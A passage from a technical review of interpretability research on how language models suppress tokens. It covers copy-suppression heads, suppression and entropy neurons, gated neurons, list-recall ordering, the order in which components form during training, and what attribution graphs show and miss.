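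On the two-name task, the same algorithm lowers "Mary" because the name movers are copying "Mary" from earlier in the sentence. McDougall and colleagues note that the negative heads don't lower it enough to change the top prediction, so here they only dampen the model's confidence. Two invented prompts show how the same rule can change the top prediction in one case and only dampen confidence in another. In each, the head lowers the copied token's score by 1.

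| | Logits before | Probabilities before | Logits after | Probabilities after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying is wrong ("love", "war", other) | 3, 2.5, 0 | 60.4%, 36.6%, 3.0% | 2, 2.5, 0 | 35.9%, 59.2%, 4.9% |
| Copying is right ("Mary", "John", other) | 3, 1, 0 | 84.4%, 11.4%, 4.2% | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |

The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. The head reduces that penalty by 0.48 when "war" is right and increases it by 0.24 when "Mary" is right. If these were the only two situations, the head would lower the average penalty as long as copying was wrong more than about a third of the time. Training could therefore favour the head even if no component can distinguish the two situations in advance.

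Measurements of confidence are consistent with this account. Most heads in GPT-2 Small make the predictions less spread out, but head 10.7 spreads them out, and does so more than any other head. Without its direct contribution, the model changes from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues don't conclude that this is why the head exists. It may form to correct crude copying by earlier layers, with better calibration as a side effect. It may also form because GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to read off the logits, which gives the model a built-in tendency to repeat the current token. That can't be the whole explanation, since the researchers also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models that use separate matrices. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that best fit the attention pattern were among the three that most opposed the right name.

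More recent figures suggest that a single suppressing head has less influence on which token wins in larger models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports replacing one such head in trained models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The logit difference fell by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59 respectively, but the models still chose the right token in 78%, 90% and 99% of cases. In the largest model, the head considerably strengthens the preference for the right token but almost never decides the choice alone. Other components may also suppress tokens, so this is not evidence that the largest model could do without suppression. The logit difference also doesn't show which of the two tokens' scores changed.

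### Neurons that write against the current token

MLP neurons also lower tokens. Geva and colleagues had interpreted neurons by the tokens they raise most. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) also looked at the tokens neurons lower most, using Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They focused on token-detecting neurons, each of which is active almost exclusively on one to five tokens, usually variants of one word. The largest model has 5,351 of these neurons in the first half of its layers.

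One of these neurons is active on "school" and its variants. It raises "girl", "boy" and "district", all plausible next words, and lowers "school" itself. Over 80% of the token-detecting neurons lower the tokens that activate them, compared with the half expected by chance.

Voita and colleagues interpret this as removing information about the current input. The residual stream at each position starts as a representation of the current token and must become a prediction of the next one, so the old content interferes with the prediction. For most texts, this is neither rival suppression nor confidence dampening, because "school" is rarely a serious candidate to follow "school". It would be rival suppression in a model with a strong built-in tendency to repeat the current token, but the rival would be the same kind of trivial error on every text.

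The evidence is also indirect. The researchers worked from activations and output weights. The neurons are in early layers, so many later layers can use or undo what they write. For example, a fifth-layer neuron that points away from "school" may have no measurable effect on the final logit of "school". The finding does show that models actively remove information, which we would miss by looking only at the tokens raised most.

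### Suppression neurons near the output

Neurons in the last layers have a much shorter path to the logits. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found many suppression neurons there, which lower the logits of a group of related tokens, such as years or tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. In five versions of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons, which raise the logits of related tokens, became increasingly common from about the middle of the model, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the very end. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

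The paper therefore revises Geva and colleagues' claim that MLPs build predictions by promoting concepts, concluding that late MLPs both promote and suppress them. This agrees with an exception in Geva and colleagues' data, where the last few layers strongly pushed down leading candidates.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that a neuron that lowers the probability of year tokens is active far more often when the next token is a year. If suppression neurons removed tokens that don't fit, they should instead be most active when those tokens are wrong. The paper suggests that such neurons become active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons, each with its own errors, together produce a well-calibrated estimate. On this view, the year neuron mostly dampens the model's confidence that a year comes next.

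This pattern is still compatible with rival suppression, because most tokens aren't years. Suppose that 1% of next tokens are years, and that the neuron is active before half of them and before 5% of all other tokens. Although the neuron is ten times as likely to be active before a year as before any other token, about 91% of its activity comes before tokens that aren't years, where lowering years helps the right answer. Settling the question would require counting how often the neuron's activity changes the top-ranked token, and in which direction. Even then, a neuron that lowers all years by about the same amount could help a model choose between a year and a word, but not between 1970 and 1971.

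Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, built these neurons into a broader account of how a model processes text. They deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and combined the results with measurements of attention, neurons and provisional predictions. They propose four overlapping stages:

- Detokenization, in which early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Deleting or moving the first layer ruins the model's predictions.
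- Feature engineering, in which the model builds up information about the text but makes little progress towards a specific next token.
- Prediction ensembling, from about halfway, in which many prediction neurons jointly turn that information into candidate tokens.
- Residual sharpening, in which the last layers remove features the model no longer needs and adjust the final probabilities.

Across 11 GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the network, and suppression neurons were densest in the final layers. The Phi models, which perform well for their size, had several times as many of both as GPT-2 and Pythia. But a large group of suppression neurons would have little effect on the answer if they were rarely active or lowered only tokens that had no chance of being chosen.

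The data also don't fully support the name "residual sharpening". If suppression neurons mainly removed rivals, the provisional predictions should become more concentrated towards the final layers, but in some Pythia models the entropy of these predictions sometimes rises there. Lad and colleagues accept that suppression neurons may either sharpen the distribution by lowering weaker candidates or flatten it by lowering the leading one. Lowering weaker candidates could include rival suppression, although it can't change which token is ahead. Lowering the leading candidate is confidence dampening unless it drops enough for another token to overtake it.

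In a smaller experiment, Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would be "ing". The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. Classifiers that combined several prediction neurons did better still. This shows that suppression neurons carry precise information about a particular token, but not when they lower that token, because a classifier can use a neuron that is active before "ing" just as well as one that is active before everything else.

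### Lowering confidence in every token at once

The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied are easier to interpret because they have almost no token-specific effect. In LLaMA2 7B, the researchers set neurons in the last layer to their average activations over 4,000 tokens, then measured how much the entropy of the predictions changed and how often the top-ranked token changed. Some neurons clearly affected entropy but rarely changed the top token. They are good evidence that models regulate confidence, but they barely support the claim that lowering competing tokens decides the answer.

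Entropy neurons do resemble copy suppression in one respect. The neuron that lowers the model's confidence on repeated text in GPT-2 Small responds to induction heads, which find the earlier occurrence of a passage and copy what came next. Stolfo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend only to the first token of the text, which stops them from copying. The neuron's activity fell almost to its level on the first occurrence of the passage. So GPT-2 Small has at least two mechanisms that limit copying. Head 10.7 lowers the copied token's logit, while the entropy neuron shrinks the differences between all the logits.

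### Suppression in newer models

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, and later work only partly confirms it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counted prediction and suppression neurons in several newer models, including looped ones, which run the same block of layers several times. In most of the looped models, these neurons tend to be in the closing layers, which run only once. Ouro is an exception, with these neurons inside its repeated block, so the first layers of each new pass have to turn something close to a token prediction back into a more general representation.

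In many recent models, the labels themselves are a problem. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and other current families use gated neurons, which have two input vectors instead of one. With x for the normalised residual stream, a gated neuron adds

Swish(g · x) × (a · x) × v

to the stream, where g and a are the input vectors, v is the output vector, and Swish is a function that is close to zero for negative numbers and close to the number itself for large positive ones. Since a · x can be negative, the same neuron can add v on one text and subtract it on another. If we reverse the signs of both a and v, the neuron behaves exactly as before, but its output weights now make a suppression neuron look like a prediction neuron. In a gated model, the output weights alone therefore can't show which tokens a neuron lowers in practice.

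Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, avoid this problem by comparing a with v, because the sign of the comparison stays the same when both vectors are reversed. The neuron usually strengthens what it detects if a and v point in similar directions, and usually weakens it if they point in opposite directions. Gerstner and Schütze call the first case enrichment and the second depletion. In all 12 models they examined, of up to 9 billion parameters, enrichment dominated the early-middle layers and the last layers tended towards depletion.

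This supports the idea that late layers reduce what earlier layers wrote, with two qualifications. First, enrichment is far more common than depletion overall. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they also read, and more than 80% of these belong to a single enrichment class. Second, depletion occurs in different layers in different generations of models. Gerstner and Schütze point out that depletion neurons appear mostly in earlier layers in GPT-2, and that Voita and colleagues also found their token-suppressing neurons early in OPT. The older results may therefore not apply to gated models.

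A depletion neuron reduces whatever is already present along its direction, so it doesn't always lower a token. It lowers "again" if earlier layers have pushed it up, and raises it if they have pushed it down. Gerstner and Schütze describe such a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B. It is often strongly active at punctuation marks where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", and they suggest that it may keep the model from choosing the similar word "again", which would be rival suppression. In other contexts where "again" is plausible, such as after "once", the same neuron weakly reinforces it. These interpretations come from weights and example texts. Gerstner and Schütze plan ablations to test whether late depletion neurons remove unneeded information, and similar experiments could show whether removing this neuron ever leads the model to choose "again".

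## The case that models promote candidates first and suppress afterwards

Suppose a model has to name three Chinese cities and has already given "Beijing". What it has learned about China still supports "Beijing", so the components that recall Chinese cities will probably promote that token again. Yan and Jia argue that the model first promotes every plausible answer and then suppresses the ones it has already given.

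In this example with invented numbers, recall produces the same scores at every step, and suppression subtracts 4 from each city already named.

| | Beijing | Shanghai | Guangzhou | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from recall | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Probabilities for the first answer | 66.2% | 24.4% | 9.0% | 0.4% |
| Second answer, with Beijing lowered | 3.5% | 69.6% | 25.6% | 1.3% |
| Third answer, with Beijing and Shanghai lowered | 11.0% | 4.0% | 81.0% | 4.0% |

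The same components could serve for many kinds of list, because recall doesn't depend on which answers have already been given and suppression doesn't depend on facts about China. But a model could also avoid repetition by suppressing first and promoting afterwards. In the two-name circuit of GPT-2 Small, S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name before the name movers promote an answer. Yan and Jia considered a similar mechanism for lists, in which the model would promote a different answer at each step.

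### The order across layers

To find out which mechanism models use, Yan and Jia asked two 32-layer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept only the questions for which all three answers were correct.

| Dataset | Questions | All correct, Llama | All correct, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
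| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 (72.6%) | 116 (69.0%) |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 261 (12.6%) | 206 (9.9%) |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 (14.6%) | 965 (11.0%) |

The low scores for songs and films are partly due to strict marking. For example, "Mission: Impossible" counted as wrong if the dataset listed only "Mission: Impossible - Fallout".

The researchers then projected the output of every attention layer and every MLP at the last position onto the vocabulary. They recorded the scores of the subject and of the first token of each answer, just before the model gave its first, second and third answers. Averaged over both models and all three datasets, the results show this sequence:

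1. In the middle layers, attention raises the subject, such as "China", which indicates that it is carrying information about the subject to the last position. It barely raises the answers, except in the cities dataset.
2. From the middle layers onwards, MLPs raise all three answers, including any the model has already given. They do this much more strongly than attention does.
3. From about layer 28, attention lowers the answers already given. Before the second answer it lowers the first, and before the third it lowers the first two. MLPs also reduce the scores of these answers at about the same depth.
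4. In the last layers, both raise the answers again, especially those not yet given. Yan and Jia suggest that this adjusts the model's confidence.

To find out which words in the prompt cause each effect, they introduced a method called Token Lens. It keeps only the part of each attention head's output that comes from chosen tokens. If p(j) is the head's attention to position j and v(j) is the vector it reads there, Token Lens computes

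Σ p(j) v(j), over the chosen positions only,

for every head in a layer. It then combines the results as the layer normally would and projects them onto the vocabulary. In the late layers, the part of attention's output that comes from an earlier answer lowers that same answer.

MLPs can't read other positions, so Yan and Jia studied them with attention knockout. They set the attention from the last position to chosen tokens to zero in every head and layer, then measured how each MLP's output changed. When the last position could not attend to an earlier answer, late MLPs gave that answer a higher score. Yan and Jia conclude that attention starts the suppression and MLPs amplify it. They measure dampening relative to the run with attention removed, so an MLP that dampens an answer may still add to that answer's score.

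Token Lens also shows that attention promotes the subject in the middle layers and suppresses it from about layer 28. The subject, "China", is a wrong answer, but MLPs seem to need it at the last position to recall the cities. In this case, promotion creates a competing candidate that later layers have to suppress.

Promotion and suppression are less separate than the sequence suggests, because earlier answers also help the model recall new ones. When the last position could not attend to "Beijing", the MLPs also promoted the remaining answers less strongly. The word "Beijing" in the prompt therefore both suppresses "Beijing" as the next answer and helps promote "Shanghai". This resembles explicit competition, but the two effects may occur through separate pathways.

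Yan and Jia also checked whether promotion and suppression happen in different attention heads. They counted a head as promoting if its score for the subject or any of the answers was more than one standard deviation above the average for heads in its layer, and as suppressing if any such score was more than one standard deviation below. Heads that promoted more often also suppressed more often. This is evidence against a strict split between promoting and suppressing heads, but not strong evidence that the two operations depend on each other, because a head that writes large outputs would pass both thresholds more often whatever its function.

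### Whether the late lowering prevents repetition

Because Yan and Jia analysed only correct lists, their data contain no cases in which the model repeated itself. If late suppression is what prevents repetition, it should be weaker in those cases, and comparing the two groups would be a good test. The selection also limits "all answers" to the three that the model went on to give, so the results don't show whether it also promoted the many other Chinese cities it could have named.

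The researchers intervened on the prompt by adding noise to the earlier answers and then restoring the original activity of selected components. Restoring the most important components raised the probability of the next answer by about 0.55. This shows that the model depends heavily on the earlier answers, but not how much of that dependence is suppression, since earlier answers also help the model recall new ones. The attention knockout experiment has a similar limitation, because it measured changes in MLP outputs rather than how often the model then repeated an answer.

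The copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied attends to tokens that the model is about to predict, so earlier layers have to promote a token before the head can suppress it. This plausibly explains why promotion comes first. Suppression neurons are also concentrated in late layers, which fits this order, although many of them may only adjust confidence.

Negation doesn't follow the same sequence. Zhou and colleagues found that in Llama, promotion of alternatives and suppression of the negated concept peaked at the same middle layer. Their search stopped at layer 18 of 32, so it could have missed later suppression. Still, the models answered better with attention in the later layers switched off, which is hard to reconcile with late attention removing wrong candidates.

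### The order across training

A model also acquires its components at different times during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin tested Pythia models at different stages of training on the two-name task, where "Mary" is right and "John", the repeated name, is wrong. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name on only 31.7% of prompts. An untrained model would score about 50%, so the model had come to systematically prefer the wrong name. Over the same period, its predictions of ordinary text steadily improved.

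The dip also appeared in nine other training runs of the same model, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the starting weights. All nine fell below 50%, with an average low of 27.7%. But the dip concerns only which of two unlikely tokens the model prefers. At this point, the repeated name has a probability of about 2.4% and the right name about 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts the top-ranked token is neither name.

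The model prefers "John" mainly because it promotes "John", rather than because it suppresses "Mary". When the researchers replaced the second "John" in the prompt with an unrelated name, the logit of "John" fell by 0.68 and the logit of "Mary" rose by only 0.15. To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's output and checked whether the model's preference for the right name improved, which identified 21 of the 144 heads in the 160M model. On new prompts, they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences in which no name was repeated, and the logit difference rose by 0.80. The equivalent heads in the 410M and 1B models had smaller effects, of 0.29 and 0.38.

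These heads copy whichever name they read. When the researchers replaced only the information the heads took from the first "John" with information about another name, the 160M model's logit for "John" fell by 2.03 and the logit for the other name rose by 2.26.

Dahiya and Blondin then selected the head whose replacement at the end of training most weakened the preference for the right name. They found that this head was almost inactive at the earlier low point.

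| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the low point | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Head's attention to the second "John", low point | 0.9% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Same, end of training | 93.4% | 33.6% | 52.7% |
| Head's direct effect on the logit of "John", low point | −0.034 | −0.005 | −0.025 |
| Same, end of training | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
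| Same, with the head's final weights | 0.85 | 1.88 | 0.98 |
| Logit difference at the end of training | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Same, with the head's output replaced | 1.13 | 1.34 | 1.63 |

The change in the 160M model is abrupt. By step 3,000, as the model starts to recover, the head already gives 84.9% of its attention to the second "John" and contributes −1.34 to its logit. Two GPT-2 models trained by another group also promote candidates before they suppress them. At step 1,500, replacing the head that later becomes suppressing changed the logit difference by about −0.002, compared with −1.93 and −1.51 at the end of training.

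### Giving an early model the later head

The most direct evidence comes from a transplant in which Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the model at its low point and changed nothing else. In the three models, this closed 35.3%, 67.9% and 40.5% of the gap in logit difference between the low point and the end of training, and raised accuracy to 68.7%, 89.3% and 81.0%. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 10.7% of the gap, so copying in final weights doesn't help much in general.

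The early head also had to learn where to attend and what to write. It wasn't just a weaker version of the later one, since multiplying its output by 16 raised the 160M model's accuracy only to 36.3%, still well below chance.

In the 410M model, the researchers also transplanted heads that promote the right name. The suppressing head alone closed 67.9% of the gap, and adding eight promoting heads raised this to 88.1%. This supports a division of labour, but the two figures don't measure the relative importance of suppression and promotion, because the researchers added the suppressing head first. The promoting heads might have closed much more of the gap if added first.

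By the end of training, the rest of the model can usually separate the names without this head, though by a smaller margin, so the transplant doesn't show that the finished model depends on it.

These experiments also measure the head's total effect, which may include more than lowering the logit of "John". The direct effects in the table show that the Pythia heads lower this logit directly. But the heads also attend from the last position to the second "John", as S-inhibition heads do, so some of the improvement may come from later heads copying "John" less.

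*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gives independent support for direct suppression in Pythia. It reports that Pythia's copy-suppression heads help on this task by lowering the wrong name's score, whereas such heads in GPT-2 Small lower the right name's score. Earlier components have already promoted both names by the time the Pythia heads act, and the heads then lower the score of the name that occurs more often in the prompt.

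### How firm the training order is

Tigges and colleagues also found that, in Pythia models of different sizes, name-mover heads emerge after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. Copy-suppression heads emerge on the same timescale, though at varying speeds. At 2.1 million tokens per step, this is roughly steps 1,000 to 3,800, the period that includes the dip and the start of the recovery. The delay between copying and suppression is therefore a small part of training, and coarse measurements can easily miss it.

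For a finer comparison, Dahiya and Blondin applied the same intervention to a group of copying heads and a group of 15 suppressing heads in a separately trained 160M model, with checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip. The copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, while the suppressing heads were reliably helpful only from step 6,000.

However, the researchers chose the copying heads at the low point and the suppressing heads at the end of training. A head that suppressed "John" early on and later took up a different function would not appear in the second group. This is a real possibility, because heads often change roles:

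- In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found a name mover that acquired its function after about 4 billion tokens and lost it at about 30 billion, although the overall algorithm stayed much the same.
- *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that the sets of induction heads at their first appearance and at the end of training overlap by only about a third.
- In Pythia-1B, the circuit that matches a verb to its subject comes to rely on a head in layer 13 instead of one in layer 15, according to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026).

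Any early suppressor was too weak to prevent the dip, and the transplant results hold whether or not one existed. But the backward trace alone shows only that one particular head was inactive. Searching for heads that lower "John" at the low point would show whether all suppression was missing.

The order across training also doesn't imply the same order across layers. The suppressing head is in the ninth of 12 layers in the 160M model, and 7 of the 21 early copying heads are in later layers. In the 410M model, 10 of the 17 copying heads come after the suppressing head. A head can't directly cancel what later layers add, so the suppressing head in these models can't directly cancel all the copying.

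### Why copying comes first

Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may be useless until the model promotes wrong candidates. Alternatively, the order may come from the training data, if copying is right more often than wrong.

Their experiments with small models show that the data alone can produce a dip. In one, the models saw sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of the sequences, all three symbols differed and the right answer was the last one. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first, and the right answer was the middle one. Accuracy on the rarer kind fell below chance in all ten training runs. In another experiment, the researchers mixed sentences from the two-name task into Wikipedia text. Accuracy temporarily fell below chance when these sentences made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, but not at 30%. These results suggest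 that a dip occurs when the exception is rare enough for the general rule to develop first. They don't show that the small models use the same heads as Pythia, and they don't rule out the other explanation.

Negation shows a similar early decline. When Zhou and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo2, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off. They suspect the model first acquired the heads that promote words associated with the negated concept. But the later improvement need not come from suppression, because negation in the finished models they studied works more by promoting alternatives.

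### Rivals that are already in the prompt

Both list questions and the two-name task require the model to avoid a token that is already in the prompt. An attention head can attend to "Beijing" or "John" and use the information there to suppress that token. The rival answer "Lyon" doesn't appear in "The capital of France is", so a head can't find it in the same way.

Two of Dahiya and Blondin's other tasks fit this distinction. In one, the prompt states the capitals of two countries and then asks for the first again, so the second capital is a wrong answer already in the text. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 8.3% during training before recovering to 91.7%. The head that later lowered the wrong capital's score had almost no effect during the dip, but replacing it at the end of training cut the logit difference from 1.97 to 0.64.

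In the other task, the model must choose a verb that agrees with its subject despite a misleading noun in between. The wrong verb form isn't in the prompt. Replacing the model's internal state at the misleading noun had a small effect of about 0.02 throughout training, and the effect never changed sign. The interventions differed between the two tasks, so the comparison is loose. To suppress a rival that is absent from the prompt, a model would have to identify the rival from its own partial predictions or from what it has learned about which tokens it tends to confuse.

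## What a negative edge in a circuit graph shows and what it misses

A feature that represents basketball could lower the logit of the rival answer "football" whenever it is active, even on a prompt like "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which doesn't mention football. Attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another and the logits on a single prompt, can show such links because each edge has a sign. A negative edge, also called an inhibitory edge, means something narrower than dampening, and many kinds of dampening produce no negative edge.

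### How researchers build the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the method at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. The researchers therefore trained a transcoder, a sparse substitute for the model's MLPs whose units, called features, are usually easier to interpret. If x is the running vector at some layer, the features that read it have the activations

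a = JumpReLU(W x),

where W holds one vector of input weights for each feature. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, so a feature is either off or positive. An active feature contributes to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. Training pushes the transcoder to reproduce the real MLP outputs with few active features. The largest transcoder for the research model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active at each token.

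A model that runs on these features alone matches the original's top prediction only about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a closer substitute for each prompt:

1. They replace every MLP with the transcoder's features.
2. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as a fixed quantity at each layer and position. These quantities become "error nodes" in the graph.
3. They freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation at their values from the real run.

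The substitute produces exactly the original logits on that prompt, and its only non-linear step is each feature's threshold. The edge from a source s to a target t is then

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activation. The weight w adds up every linear route from the source's output to the target's input, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. All the edges into a feature add up to the number that JumpReLU receives. A negative edge between two features therefore has an exact meaning: given the attention and normalisation of that run, the source subtracted this amount from the target's input.

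### A four-node example

Suppose a graph for "The capital of France is" has four nodes. Feature S represents capital cities and has an activation of 2. Feature R represents French cities other than the capital. The other two nodes are the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon". The rest of the model adds 1 to each logit and 3 to the input of R, and all thresholds are zero.

| Edge | Source's activation | Weight | Edge |
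|---|---|---|---|
| S to "Paris" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| S to "Lyon" | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| S to R | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| R to "Lyon" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

R has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1, and the logits are 3 for "Paris" and 1 for "Lyon". If we switch S off, the activation of R rises to 3, the logits become 1 and 4, and "Lyon" wins. S therefore improves the logit difference by 5. It contributes 2 by raising "Paris", 1 by lowering "Lyon" directly and 2 by weakening R. Someone who looked only at the edges into "Lyon" would see that R supports it but miss that S had cut that support by two thirds.

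Negative edges can also raise a logit. Suppose R doesn't affect "Lyon" but lowers "Paris", with a weight of −1. R subtracts 1 from "Paris" when S is active and 3 when S is off. S therefore raises "Paris" by 2 through a path of two negative edges, because it inhibits an inhibitor. As long as the features on a path stay active, the path's effect has the same sign as the product of its edge weights. So the number of negative edges in a graph doesn't measure how much of the computation lowers anything.

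### A negative edge to "football"

Ameisen and colleagues report a graph with negative edges to the logit of a rival token. Their research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", with 65% confidence. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, including "football". Another runs from the name to features related to basketball. These features have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

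This has the form of explicit competition. Chughtai and colleagues found a different pattern with nearly the same prompt in Pythia-2.8b, where the name led one head to raise "football" almost as much as "basketball".

However, the edge may only mean that the features raise "football" less than they raise the average token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe the open-source version of the algorithm in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, where they apply it to Qwen-3 models. This version calculates the edges into a token's logit using that token's row of the unembedding matrix minus the average row. Suppose S in the example adds 5 to "Paris", 2 to "Lyon" and 3 to the average token. The graph would still show edges of 2 and −1, although S raises both candidates' logits.

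Subtracting the vocabulary mean doesn't affect the comparison between the two candidates, because their edges differ by 3 either way. But it does mean that every feature that directly affects the probabilities must have a negative edge to some token. The edge to "football" is informative mainly because "football" is a serious candidate.

Ameisen and colleagues also suppressed the basketball features, which had a large effect on the model's answer. But suppressing them removes both the support for "basketball" and the push against "football", so the result doesn't show how much the negative edges matter.

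### Dampening without a negative edge

Frozen attention hides any suppression that works by redirecting attention, as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 Small. A graph of that circuit could show the name movers carrying more from "Mary" than from "John", but not that earlier heads had caused the difference. In a simpler example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows the first "Sally" raising the logit of "Sally" but doesn't show why any head attended to that word. They found many prompts where this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless".

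Freezing the normalisation hides other kinds of dampening. Entropy neurons act through the final divisor, so their edges to the logits would be close to zero. Normalisation can also dampen a feature gradually. In many models, including the research model, the running vector grows from layer to layer, so new information can outweigh old information without subtracting it. The model then has to amplify a feature repeatedly to keep it readable, which can appear in a graph as a long chain of positive edges even if the feature's relative strength stays the same.

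Complete inhibition is the hardest to see because attribution graphs include only active features by default. Suppose the rest of the model adds 1.5 rather than 3 to R's input. S still subtracts 2, so the input is −0.5 and R is off. The graph then omits R and its edges, even though without S, R would have added 1.5 to "Lyon".

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, describes a real example of this in Haiku. Features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features, which would otherwise lead the model to decline a question. Haiku answers questions about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the default graph leaves them out for the same reason. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". The circuit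 is evidence that suppression can help decide what a recent model does, although the suppressed alternative is declining to answer rather than a competing fact.

Comparing pairs of prompts requires some idea of what to look for. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search, in which researchers remove active features one at a time and record which inactive features switch on.

Weights that apply across all prompts don't solve the problem either. Almost every pair of features has some weight between them, and many of these weights never matter because the two features are never active together. Filtering out those pairs also removes the strongest inhibition, because a feature that always switches another off is never active at the same time as it.

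Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights of 1,000 sampled features over about 150 million tokens. Large negative weights were noticeably less common among pairs of features that were ever active together. In some of the strongly negative pairs that were never active together, one feature may have successfully inhibited the other, while in others the negative weight may be an accident of fitting millions of features into one vector. The activations alone aren't enough to tell which explanation applies.

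### What pruning removes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

The influence calculation takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node to sum to one. It then adds up the strength of all paths to the logits, weighting each logit by its token's probability. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a negative edge is as likely to be kept as a positive edge of the same size into the same node. The paper mentions setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would ignore inhibition when deciding what to keep.

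Edge scores are weighted by token probability, so the further a model pushes a rival token down, the more likely pruning is to remove the edges that pushed it down. In the original four-node example, "Paris" has a probability of 88.1% and "Lyon" 11.9%, if these are the only two tokens. S supplies 2 of the 3 units flowing into "Paris", so that edge scores 2/3 × 0.881 = 0.587. It supplies 1 of the 3 absolute units flowing into "Lyon", so that edge scores 1/3 × 0.119 = 0.040. The edge to "Paris" is only twice as large as the edge to "Lyon", but its score is about 15 times as high.

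A rival token's logit may not be in the graph. Hanna and Ameisen include only as many logits as they need to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 96%, the graph contains only the "Paris" logit, so it can't show any direct suppression of "Lyon".

A component's influence score also doesn't show how well it separates two candidates. Components that promote the whole category can dominate the score even if others determine which candidate the model chooses. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" by planning the next word, as in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". Features for the planned word accounted for a fairly small share of the influence, probably because many other features promote both articles. Yet switching off the planning features made the models less likely to choose "an" where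 it was correct.

Error nodes leave further gaps because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If an error node lowers a rival, the graph can't show why. The normalised reconstruction error of the largest transcoders was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. In one extreme case, Haiku refused an obfuscated request to write malware, and error nodes made up almost all of the graph at the words of the request. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal.

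Most published diagrams simplify the graph again by merging features into labelled groups. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does this for Gemma 2 on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph has 1,182 features after an initial cut, and the method places 458 of them in eight groups, including "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". The grouped graph scores 0.83 on a lenient measure of how much of the computation it explains, but 0.53 on a stricter one that doesn't count partial explanations. An inhibitory feature that doesn't fit any of the eight labels would not appear in the diagram.

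### Circuits made only of positive edges

Some methods leave out inhibition by design. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, studied how image models recognise abstract concepts such as "angry" from concrete cues such as fire. They start at the logit of the concept, give it a credit of 1, and trace only positive edges backwards. Each node divides its credit among its sources in proportion to their edges:

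credit(s) = Σ [A(s→t) / Σ A(s'→t)] × credit(t),

where the outer sum runs over the targets of s and the inner one over all positive sources of t.

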